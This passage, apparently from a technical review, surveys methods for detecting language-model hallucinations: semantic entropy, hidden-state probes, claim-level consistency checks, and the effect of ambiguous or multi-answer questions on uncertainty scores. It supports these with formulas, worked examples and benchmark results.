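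IUQ has the model answer up to three questions about each claim in a separate session, without the biography. The model then estimates how much its answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. IUQ combines this estimate with the share of new versions that support the claim. It also counts part of the doubt about a claim against later claims, with less weight the further away they are.

On biographies, the average AUROC over six models was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for counting the versions that support a claim. On a broader set of topics, the figures were 0.740 and 0.723. Most of the gain came from the separate questions. In a further test on biographies with four models, carrying uncertainty over from earlier claims to later ones raised the average only from 0.849 to 0.856. The method used about 47% more tokens than a graph method, and Fan and colleagues did not compare it with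 semantic entropy. Their published formula multiplies the share of supporting versions by the contradiction score, which would wrongly give a claim that no version supports an uncertainty of zero. The code presumably combines them differently.

### Smaller units, whole texts and mathematics

Most of these methods depend on recognizing the same claim in differently written texts. *DECK* (2026) lists this as an open problem for samples with paraphrased or reordered content. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) reduces the original text and the samples to facts in a fixed format, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and scores each fact separately. This removes differences in sentence structure, but two texts may still describe the same relation in different words.

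*Embedding Trust* (2025) turns each version of a response into an embedding and computes the von Neumann entropy of the similarities between the embeddings. On responses of around 500 words, this predicted factual accuracy better than LUQ, a method that checks each sentence against resampled texts. The embedding method needs no claim matching or entailment checks, but it scores the response as a whole, so it can't identify which claims are false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead uses probes of the model's internal state to flag invented entities.

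Much of the evidence comes from biographies, where a claim can usually be checked on its own. In mathematics, two solutions can share nearly all their steps and end with different answers, or reach the same answer by different steps. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) tested other consistency-based detectors on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from a US mathematics competition. The detectors did well on biographies. On the competition problems, they flagged wrong solutions but had trouble recognizing correct ones.

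Part of that imbalance comes from the study's metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common each type of solution is. About 86% of the solutions contained errors, so random scoring would give an area of about 0.86 for detecting wrong solutions and about 0.14 for recognizing correct ones.

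## Predicting the score from a model's internal state

Checks based on sampling need extra text from the model, such as ten more short answers or several new biographies. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) computed semantic entropy once for a fixed set of questions, then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's hidden state whether the entropy was high. The classifier can score a new question without further sampling.

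Researchers call this kind of classifier a linear probe. A model has a separate hidden state for every token at every layer (Llama 2 7B has 32 layers), so the researchers also had to choose which one to use as the probe's input.

### Training a probe

Kossen and colleagues build a semantic entropy probe in five steps:

1. The model answers a question once by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every position.
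2. The software stores the hidden state at one chosen layer and token.
3. The model samples ten more answers at temperature 1, and the software computes their discrete semantic entropy.
4. After repeating this for 1,000 to 2,000 questions, the researchers divide the entropies into "high" and "low".
5. A logistic regression learns to predict the high or low label from the stored hidden state.

The cut-off γ in step 4 is the one that leaves the scores in each group closest to that group's average:

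$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_\gamma\left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.61, 1.83 and 2.30. A cut-off between 0.50 and 1.61 leaves a total squared error of 0.38. Moving the cut-off down one question raises the error to 1.80, and moving it up one raises the error to 1.57. The first three questions therefore count as low and the last three as high. In the experiments, splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

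The logistic regression turns a hidden state **h** into a probability:

$$P(\text{high}\mid\mathbf{h})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 0.8 and −0.5, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.6, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability of high entropy would be 0.82. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers, which takes negligible computation compared with running the model.

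The probe's labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. An accuracy probe has the same design but needs those marks because it learns to predict whether the answer was correct. The embedding regression in the *Nature* experiments was an accuracy probe.

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at two points. The first is the last token of the question, before the answer begins, so a system could decline to answer after a single pass through the question. The second is the last token of the answer, where the hidden state also reflects what the model wrote. In both cases, the probe's target is the entropy of the question as a whole, so if a model alternates between two answers, the label is the same whether its greedy answer is right or wrong.

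The method requires access to hidden states, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface. They can still use the discrete form of semantic entropy, which doesn't require that access.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The first test measured how well the probes could predict semantic entropy. For short answers, they distinguished high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, the layer and the set of questions. Predictions from the model's internal state before the answer began were only slightly worse than those from its state at the end of the answer.

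Later layers generally did best when answers were a few words long, but intermediate layers often did best when the models answered in full sentences. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly determine the next token, which in a full sentence often depends on grammar or word choice rather than the facts.

A probe that predicts entropy well may still predict errors poorly, so the researchers tested error prediction separately. On the kind of questions used in training, semantic entropy probes did about as well as accuracy probes, which is a good result because the semantic entropy probes were trained without access to the correct answers. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favor of the accuracy probe to 2.8 points in favor of the semantic entropy probe, where one point is 0.01.

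The semantic entropy probes did better on unfamiliar questions. The researchers trained each probe on one of four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ or NQ-Open) and tested it on the other three. The table gives the average lead over accuracy probes, with standard errors:

| Model | Answers | Lead in AUROC points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
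| Llama 2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Sentences | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Sentences | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

Neither kind of probe matched the methods that sample ten answers, which included semantic entropy itself, naive entropy and P(True).

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the entropy probes' lead over accuracy probes. First, uncertainty is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should reflect it more directly than correctness, which depends on outside facts and noisy grading. Consistent with this, the entropy probes predicted entropy more accurately than the accuracy probes predicted correctness. Second, an accuracy probe may learn which topics are hard in its training set. If a model often fails on questions about genes, the probe could learn to flag that topic, which wouldn't help with questions about films.

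The second explanation also suggests that the gap might shrink if accuracy probes had more varied training data, since a probe trained on a single set of questions has little chance to learn which patterns hold elsewhere. Semantic entropy probes could improve too, and more easily, because they can learn from any suitable questions without an answer key. The researchers propose using questions written by another language model.

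Like the embedding regression, both kinds of probe had far more weights than training examples. For the main comparisons, the researchers trained the probes on 2,000 questions, using the combined hidden states of five neighboring layers, which total 20,480 numbers for Llama 2 7B. A standard penalty on large weights reduces the risk of fitting accidental patterns but doesn't remove it.

### Yes-or-no questions and the added passage

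A probe can score well without measuring uncertainty about facts, as may have happened on BioASQ. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC for predicting high entropy on BioASQ was very high even in the early layers, where the model has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues think the probe was probably recognizing yes-or-no questions, which are common in BioASQ and rare in the other sets.

If the only possible meanings are "yes" and "no", semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while ten answers with different meanings to an open question score ln 10, or about 2.30. With any cut-off above 0.69, every yes-or-no question counts as low-entropy, even if the model's answers are evenly split. A probe could then classify these questions correctly from their wording alone.

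This also complicates the transfer results for Llama 2 7B, where semantic entropy probes had a particularly large lead over accuracy probes when BioASQ was the test set. BioASQ includes yes-or-no questions, which a model has a fair chance of guessing correctly. A probe that detects how many answers are possible could therefore predict errors better there, even without any information about what the model has learned. This would not explain the lead on the other test sets.

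To check for such shortcuts, the researchers made the questions easier for the model by adding the passages that TriviaQA supplies, which make the answers easy to find and which they normally leave out. They trained a probe only on questions without passages, then tested it on Llama 2 7B with and without them. Adding the passages raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

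This is good evidence against the simplest shortcuts, because the question stayed the same while the score changed. But the prompt also became longer and began with a block of text, and either change could have affected the hidden state. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would have separated the effect of useful information from that of any extra text. The paper's appendix also lists Llama 2 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA without passages as 64.8%, far above the 26% in this test, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

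### Later tests of probes

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested semantic entropy, semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds of probe read the hidden state of the prompt. On TriviaQA, the better choice between full semantic entropy and an accuracy probe depended on the model:

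| Model | Semantic entropy | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The two scores ranked the questions in only moderately similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). For Qwen, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of 0, but the accuracy probe gave them different scores.

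The researchers therefore combined the signals with a second logistic regression, which takes an entropy score and the accuracy probe's score as inputs. Averaged over the four models, the combination had a higher AUROC than the entropy score alone on all three question sets, whether that score came from sampling or from a semantic entropy probe. Combining the two probes still requires only one pass through the model. But the accuracy probe needs labeled answers, and avoiding that need is the main convenience of a semantic entropy probe. The combined score also has a small unfair advantage, because the second regression was fitted to the same examples as the accuracy probe.

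*OpenHalDet* compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its table of results includes a row for the semantic entropy probe, but its appendix explains that the software fitted this probe to labels of correct and hallucinated answers. The row therefore describes a linear accuracy probe and can't confirm or refute the findings of Kossen and colleagues. It does show how much such a probe depends on the model. These are the average AUROCs over the benchmark's question-answering datasets:

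| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy probe (listed as SEP) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on correctness | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| ICR Probe | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

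Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of an answer are under the model that produced it. It requires no training, yet on two of the four models it beat the linear probe, which was trained on labeled examples from each dataset. SAPLMA was more consistent on questions and scored 0.86 to 0.93 on a test of whether models called software tools correctly, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on one-sentence summaries of news articles.

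*ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, instead of reading it at one layer. In the original experiments on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the probe's underlying scores were stable across four datasets. But in the *OpenHalDet* comparison, the probe was one of the weakest detectors on questions, which suggests that a good result in a method's first paper is a poor guide to its performance on other models and tasks.

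### Probes trained on invented names and dates

Like basic semantic entropy, a probe that gives one score per question can't identify which statements in a long answer are false. Han, Kossen, Gal and others later developed linear probes for long answers, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a step toward practical use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* scores every token while the model is still writing.

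The researchers used factual labels instead of entropy as the training target. They collected long answers to questions about people, science, court cases and other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each name, date, citation or similar entity as supported or unsupported. A linear probe near the end of the model learned to predict those labels from each token's hidden state.

One difficulty is that only part of a phrase may be wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie only in the last two digits. Early in training, the probe learns from every token in the phrase, but training gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token. One high score is then enough to flag a phrase as false, so every token in a true phrase must score low. If the tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the phrase scores 0.9.

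The researchers compared a linear probe, a stronger "LoRA" probe and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. LoRA adds small trainable parts to the model's own layers. With Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
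| Competition mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had no training on mathematics, so they seem to detect more than invented names. The gap between semantic entropy and the linear probe was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B outside long texts. Semantic entropy scored 0.91 and the probe 0.92 on TriviaQA, and they scored 0.85 and 0.845 on mathematics.

The comparison favors the probes in one respect. Semantic entropy had no training, while the probes were trained on about 25,000 labeled answers, and the same labeling system produced the training labels and the test labels for long answers. If the system made systematic mistakes, a probe that learned to repeat them would be scored as correct. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with the labels 84% of the time. In a test with inserted errors, the system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also labeled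 an entity as hallucinated when the search found too little information, so a probe might learn to flag obscure facts as well as false ones.

Even so, label noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.16 on long factual answers, since the probes also did well on TriviaQA, which comes with its own reference answers. The results show that factual labels can be worth collecting when the training material resembles the text to be checked. Linear probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. The loss was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long texts were tested on short answers. Kossen and colleagues trained their semantic entropy probes on answers of a sentence or less, so those probes may also do worse on long texts.

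The probes are still far from dependable. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe catches 65% of the unsupported ones in long factual answers and the LoRA probe catches 72%. The probes can also miss a false relation between real things, such as a real scientist credited with a prize that someone else won. The LoRA probe's added weights can also alter the model's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities removed nearly all of that effect and left the AUROC at 0.89.

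### Probes with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and include them in the prompt, but the model may still contradict them. An earlier detector, ReDeEP, looks for two causes of this, too little use of the documents and too much reliance on what the model learned in training. It measures the use of documents by comparing the hidden state of each new token with those of the document tokens that receive the most attention. It measures reliance on stored knowledge by computing how much each feed-forward block changes the model's prediction of the next word. These blocks are the parts of each layer that are thought to hold much of that knowledge.

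Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, argues that these measures react to wording as well as meaning, so that two equivalent answers can get very different scores. The proposed remedy is to replace both measures with readings from semantic entropy probes. For the use of documents, SEReDeEP compares the reading at the new token with the readings at the document tokens it attends to:

$$\text{context score}=\frac{\text{reading at new token}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

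Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the document readings. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a reading of 0.6 at the new token gives a score of 3. For stored knowledge, the method takes the absolute difference between the probe's readings before and after a feed-forward block. If the block moves the reading from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.3.

Wang reports that SEReDeEP was 3% to 10% more accurate than ReDeEP. This suggests the readings are useful features, but it is less clear whether they still measure semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues validated their probes at the end of the question and the end of the answer, where the score refers to a definite set of possible answers, but a word in the middle of a retrieved document has no such set.

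### Whether models know what they don't know

The success of these methods bears on an older claim, made by Kadavath and colleagues in their 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They introduced P(True) and trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Farquhar and colleagues argue that semantic entropy reveals even more of this knowledge, but that models cannot report it: "they just don't know they know what they don't know."

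Probes support part of that argument. If a linear classifier can recover the uncertainty before the answer begins, the information must be present in the model at that point. But a classifier can also recover information that the rest of the model does not use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes, but Kossen and colleagues altered only the prompt.

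Other researchers have made such interventions. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* cites two 2025 studies that found directions in the hidden state that indicate whether a model has knowledge of a person or thing. Those directions affect whether the model tries to answer or declines, so models do use some internal signals of this kind. A model with such a signal may still guess if its training rewarded guessing.

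A stronger claim is that models monitor their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviewed experiments that seemed to support it. In one, researchers computed labels from a model's hidden states and showed the model some labeled sentences, and the model could then predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also derived labels from a probe trained on randomly shuffled data, which removed the link to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

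The same control would be useful for semantic entropy probes. A classifier given only the words of the question would show how much of a probe's success comes from recognizing hard topics or yes-or-no questions. The high scores in the early layers on BioASQ suggest that much of the success on that dataset could come from these cues.

Singh and colleagues also point out that a signal can vary with a model's state without representing that state. A classifier can read from the hidden states whether a film review is positive, but nobody takes this as evidence that the model is inspecting its own thoughts about the film. The objection applies to treating probes as proof of self-knowledge, but not to using them as hallucination detectors, which need only a reliable correlation.

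The correlation may capture recall rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete more than 12,000 factual sentences, then divided the errors by how much the model had relied on the subject's name. Their example of strong reliance is a model answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a real association between Obama and the city, and in the paper's example the same association gives a correct answer to where he studied. An error with weak reliance would be naming a random city for Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing.

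To measure reliance, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers. They then tested how well accuracy probes separated each kind of error from correct answers. A probe on Llama's last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93 for errors without an association but only 0.69 for associated errors. For Mistral, they were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability of the answer, which requires no probe, had an AUROC on Llama of 0.86 for errors without an association and 0.49 for associated errors, which is no better than guessing.

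Cheang and colleagues' definition of associated errors makes some similarity to correct answers inevitable, because both involve a strong flow of information from the name. They acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they corrupted the hidden states directly, which was not part of the labeling. Their results are for one-phrase completions and probes trained on correctness. Semantic entropy probes would probably also have trouble detecting associated errors, because the model's predictions were about as concentrated for them as for correct answers.

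Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated errors, which helps explain why probes do well on average. But the share was higher for better-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, rising from about 1% of errors on the least-viewed subjects to 29% on the most-viewed. Probes may therefore be least reliable on the famous people and places that users are most likely to ask about.

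## When answers vary without being wrong

Semantic entropy can be high even when every sampled answer is right. Suppose a user asks a model to name a city in France, and ten samples give Paris four times, Lyon three times, Marseille twice and Nice once. The discrete semantic entropy is 1.28, well above the 0.69 for Sotorasib when the answers split evenly between the right and the wrong target. Perfect clustering would not remove this false warning, unlike the one about BSkyB, which came from the way the software grouped the answers.

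Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the example "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. They imagine several models answering it. Two of them give a different answer each time and get the maximum entropy, although one gives only sensible answers and the other gets some wrong. A third model mostly repeats the same nonsense and gets a low entropy.

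Standard test sets contain many such questions. One of the five sets in the *Nature* experiments was NQ-Open, and a later dataset, AmbigQA, lists the plausible readings of NQ-Open questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that AmbigQA's creators found more than half of them ambiguous, and it puts the share in TriviaQA at about 16%. For example, the answer to "What is the most common rock in Earth's crust?" is granite for the continents but mafic rock for the crust under the oceans. Some false alarms on such questions probably lowered the AUROC in the *Nature* article, which was 0.79.

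### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a question that leaves the answer open, so it remains however well the model is trained. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so better training could reduce it. If the model has learned the relevant geography, its uncertainty about the French cities question is only aleatoric. When it is asked for a birthday it never learned, the uncertainty is only epistemic.

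Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish between the two, but they also describe the errors their method detects as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge."

Aichberger and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. They start with one trained model, whose distribution over meaning clusters is *p*, and consider other models that could plausibly have produced the training data, with distributions *q*. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

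$$\text{total}=\underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first part is exactly semantic entropy. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose a model gives G12C a probability of 0.9 and G12D 0.1. If half of the plausible alternative models agree and the other half reverse the probabilities, the aleatoric part is 0.33 and the epistemic part is 0.88. Semantic entropy would therefore miss most of the uncertainty here. Estimating the epistemic part would take many alternative versions of a model with billions of parameters, and Aichberger and colleagues leave this to future work.

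They concentrate on estimating the first part more accurately, which is the purpose of SDLG, their method of changing one word in an answer and letting the model complete the rest. To choose the word, SDLG gives the entailment model two copies of the first answer and calculates which changes would push its verdict from entailment to contradiction. It then averages three scores:

- how strongly the existing word affects the verdict
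- how closely a replacement matches the change needed
- how probable the replacement is under the language model

The new answer starts with the highest-ranked replacement token and is weighted by that token's probability, so a token with a 5% probability gives the answer a weight of 0.05. These steps improve the estimate of how much a model's answers vary, but they can't identify why the answers vary. For the question about French cities, SDLG would search for more cities, all of which would be correct answers.

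The label "aleatoric" is also misleading, because the formula uses the model's own probabilities as if they described the world. A model that spreads its guesses about an unknown birthday over the whole year has high aleatoric uncertainty by this definition, although the question has only one right answer. The analysis therefore doesn't refute the claim that semantic entropy detects a lack of knowledge, but the claim does need the further assumption that the question has a single right answer.

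### What the answers alone can reveal

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show why that assumption matters. They define both kinds of uncertainty by reference to the true distribution of answers, *p*\*:

$$\text{total}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If a question has only one right answer, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model assigns to that answer. A model that divides its probability evenly among ten answers assigns the right one at most 0.1, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high when entropy is low, because the model may be confidently wrong, but Tomov and colleagues prove that such cases are rare if the model is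 accurate on average and usually confident.

The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0 if both are right and equally common, but 0.69 if only one is right, even though the model's answers look the same in both cases.

Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any distribution a model gives over *K* answers, one possible true distribution makes the epistemic uncertainty zero and another makes it at least ln *K*. No calculation based only on the model's distribution can distinguish these cases, so a detector needs other information, which extra samples and better clustering can't provide.

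### Inserting earlier answers into the prompt

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one source of such information in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). They ask the model a question, insert its answer into the prompt and ask again. The idea is that the inserted answer should have little effect if the model has learned the subject well, but may change its next response if it hasn't.

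Mutual information measures the influence. It compares the probability of each pair of answers with what it would be if the second answer did not depend on the first:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

In the following invented example, the model is equally likely to give either of two answers at first. An inserted city has no effect on its next answer about France, but the model repeats an inserted drug target 90% of the time:

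| First answer, then next answer | French city | Drug target |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, then B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Semantic entropy of the first answer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.37 |

Semantic entropy is the same for both questions, while mutual information is higher for the one the model is guessing on. But the result depends on how the model reacts to the inserted text. If inserting "Lyon" led the model to name a different city 90% of the time, the mutual information would again be 0.37, and the false alarm would return. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned.

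### Tests on questions with several answers

To test the methods, Tomov and colleagues needed a true distribution of answers for each question. They took questions from AmbigQA and from *MAQA* (2024), which introduced a set of questions with several right answers, and counted how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

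The results below are concordance scores, the chance that, of two questions, the one a method scores higher also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inserted answers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
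| Gemma 3 12B | Inserted answers | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Semantic entropy | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Inserted answers | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Inserting answers gave almost no advantage on the questions the method was designed for. Combining the three models, which roughly approximates the epistemic part of Aichberger and colleagues' formula, did no better. The combination scored 0.85 on TriviaQA but only 0.51 on MAQA.

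The contrast was sharper in larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models give varied answers mostly when they lack the relevant knowledge, while larger models' answers come closer to the true spread of right answers.

The table covers models without instruction tuning. In the tuned versions, entropy fell to zero for most questions, including many with several right answers. This should reduce false alarms, but it also leaves less variation to measure. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score dropped from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B.

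The test penalizes models for answers that most users would accept. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty in this test is about 0.9 because it never mentions Anna. The low scores therefore show that semantic entropy doesn't track how well a model reproduces the frequencies in Wikipedia, but it may still be better at predicting wrong answers.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well wrong answers can be predicted. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has more than one. The third omits a detail needed to answer it, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

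They report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which rescales the area under the rejection accuracy curve so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The averages over five models, including GPT-4.1, were:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Naive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.587 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.425 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 | 0.439 |
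| All three kinds | 0.425 | 0.426 |

Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its value on questions with several right answers but remained useful. Difficulty doesn't explain the loss, since the models were about as accurate on these questions as on questions with one right answer. Grouping answers by meaning made almost no difference in any row.

Questions with several right answers raised the uncertainty scores, as expected. Ambiguous questions often got low scores, because the models almost never asked for clarification and tended to choose one reading and answer it consistently. *MAQA* had found a related difference, with AUROC falling much more on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones. In the experiments by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. Ambiguity therefore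 causes fewer false alarms than the example of the date suggests, but a low score doesn't show that the model has understood what the user meant.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested the inserted-answer method. With Qwen3 14B, its PRR was 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.42 and 0.64 for semantic entropy. With Llama 3.1 8B, its PRR was 0.75 on TriviaQA but only about 0.16 on AmbigQA. That low score was about the same for ambiguous and clear questions, so ambiguity alone can't explain the method's poor results on AmbigQA.

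### Measured remedies

One remedy is to estimate separately whether a question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the probability of ambiguity, *â*. Two other networks predict errors from the uncertainty score, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. The system combines their outputs, *E*<sub>clear</sub> and *E*<sub>amb</sub>:

$$\text{error score}=(1-\hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}}+\hat a\,E_{\text{amb}}$$

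With Qwen3 14B, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, the PRR barely rose on either set. The researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, which may have inflated the results.

Knowing about ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Using the true ambiguity labels instead of the predictions raised the Qwen scores only to 0.47 and 0.67. For the inserted-answer method on TriviaQA, the predictions raised the PRR from 0.20 to 0.57, while the true labels left it at 0.20. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The predictor may also pick up other signs of error, since the features they collected for it include the model's hidden states.

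Ilia and Aziz propose a different measure, ProbAR. A classifier judges whether each of ten samples is an adequate response, and the share of adequate ones is the confidence score. Ten different French cities would score 1.0. In tests on OPT models, ProbAR outperformed semantic entropy on both ambiguous and clear questions. However, the classifier has to recognize a right answer. This is feasible when the answer is in a passage the classifier can read, but the drug question would require information about Sotorasib's target, which semantic entropy doesn't need.

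A system can also clarify the question and check whether the uncertainty falls. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses clarified versions of a question to separate uncertainty caused by ambiguity in the question from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. It attributes most of the uncertainty about "What is the lowest # on the FM dial" to the question, since the answer depends on the country. For a clear question about the Royal Proclamation, it finds high epistemic uncertainty.

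Uncertainty caused by ambiguity is hard to separate from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorted AmbigQA questions by the apparent source of Llama 3 8B's uncertainty, then clarified them. Uncertainty fell by 37% for questions sorted as ambiguous, but also by 24% for those sorted as knowledge gaps. A clarified question contains more information, which may help the model retrieve the answer as well as interpret the question. A drop in uncertainty after clarification is therefore only weak evidence that the original question was ambiguous.

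## Wrong answers that the model repeats every time

Semantic entropy misses a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, because the score is as low as it would be for a right answer repeated every time. Such a mistake is called a self-consistent error. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* article: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

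### Why a repeated error looks safe

Discrete semantic entropy is 0 when all the samples are in one cluster, even if the answer they share is wrong. Entropy is never negative, so no right answer can score lower.

This limits the AUROC. A repeated error ties with a right answer if that answer's samples also agree, which counts as half a success, and has the lower score if they vary. If *q* is the share of right answers with a score of 0, then on repeated errors

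$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the samples agree for 80% of the right answers, the AUROC is 0.40, which is worse than guessing. It reaches 0.5 only if every right answer also scores 0, in which case the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

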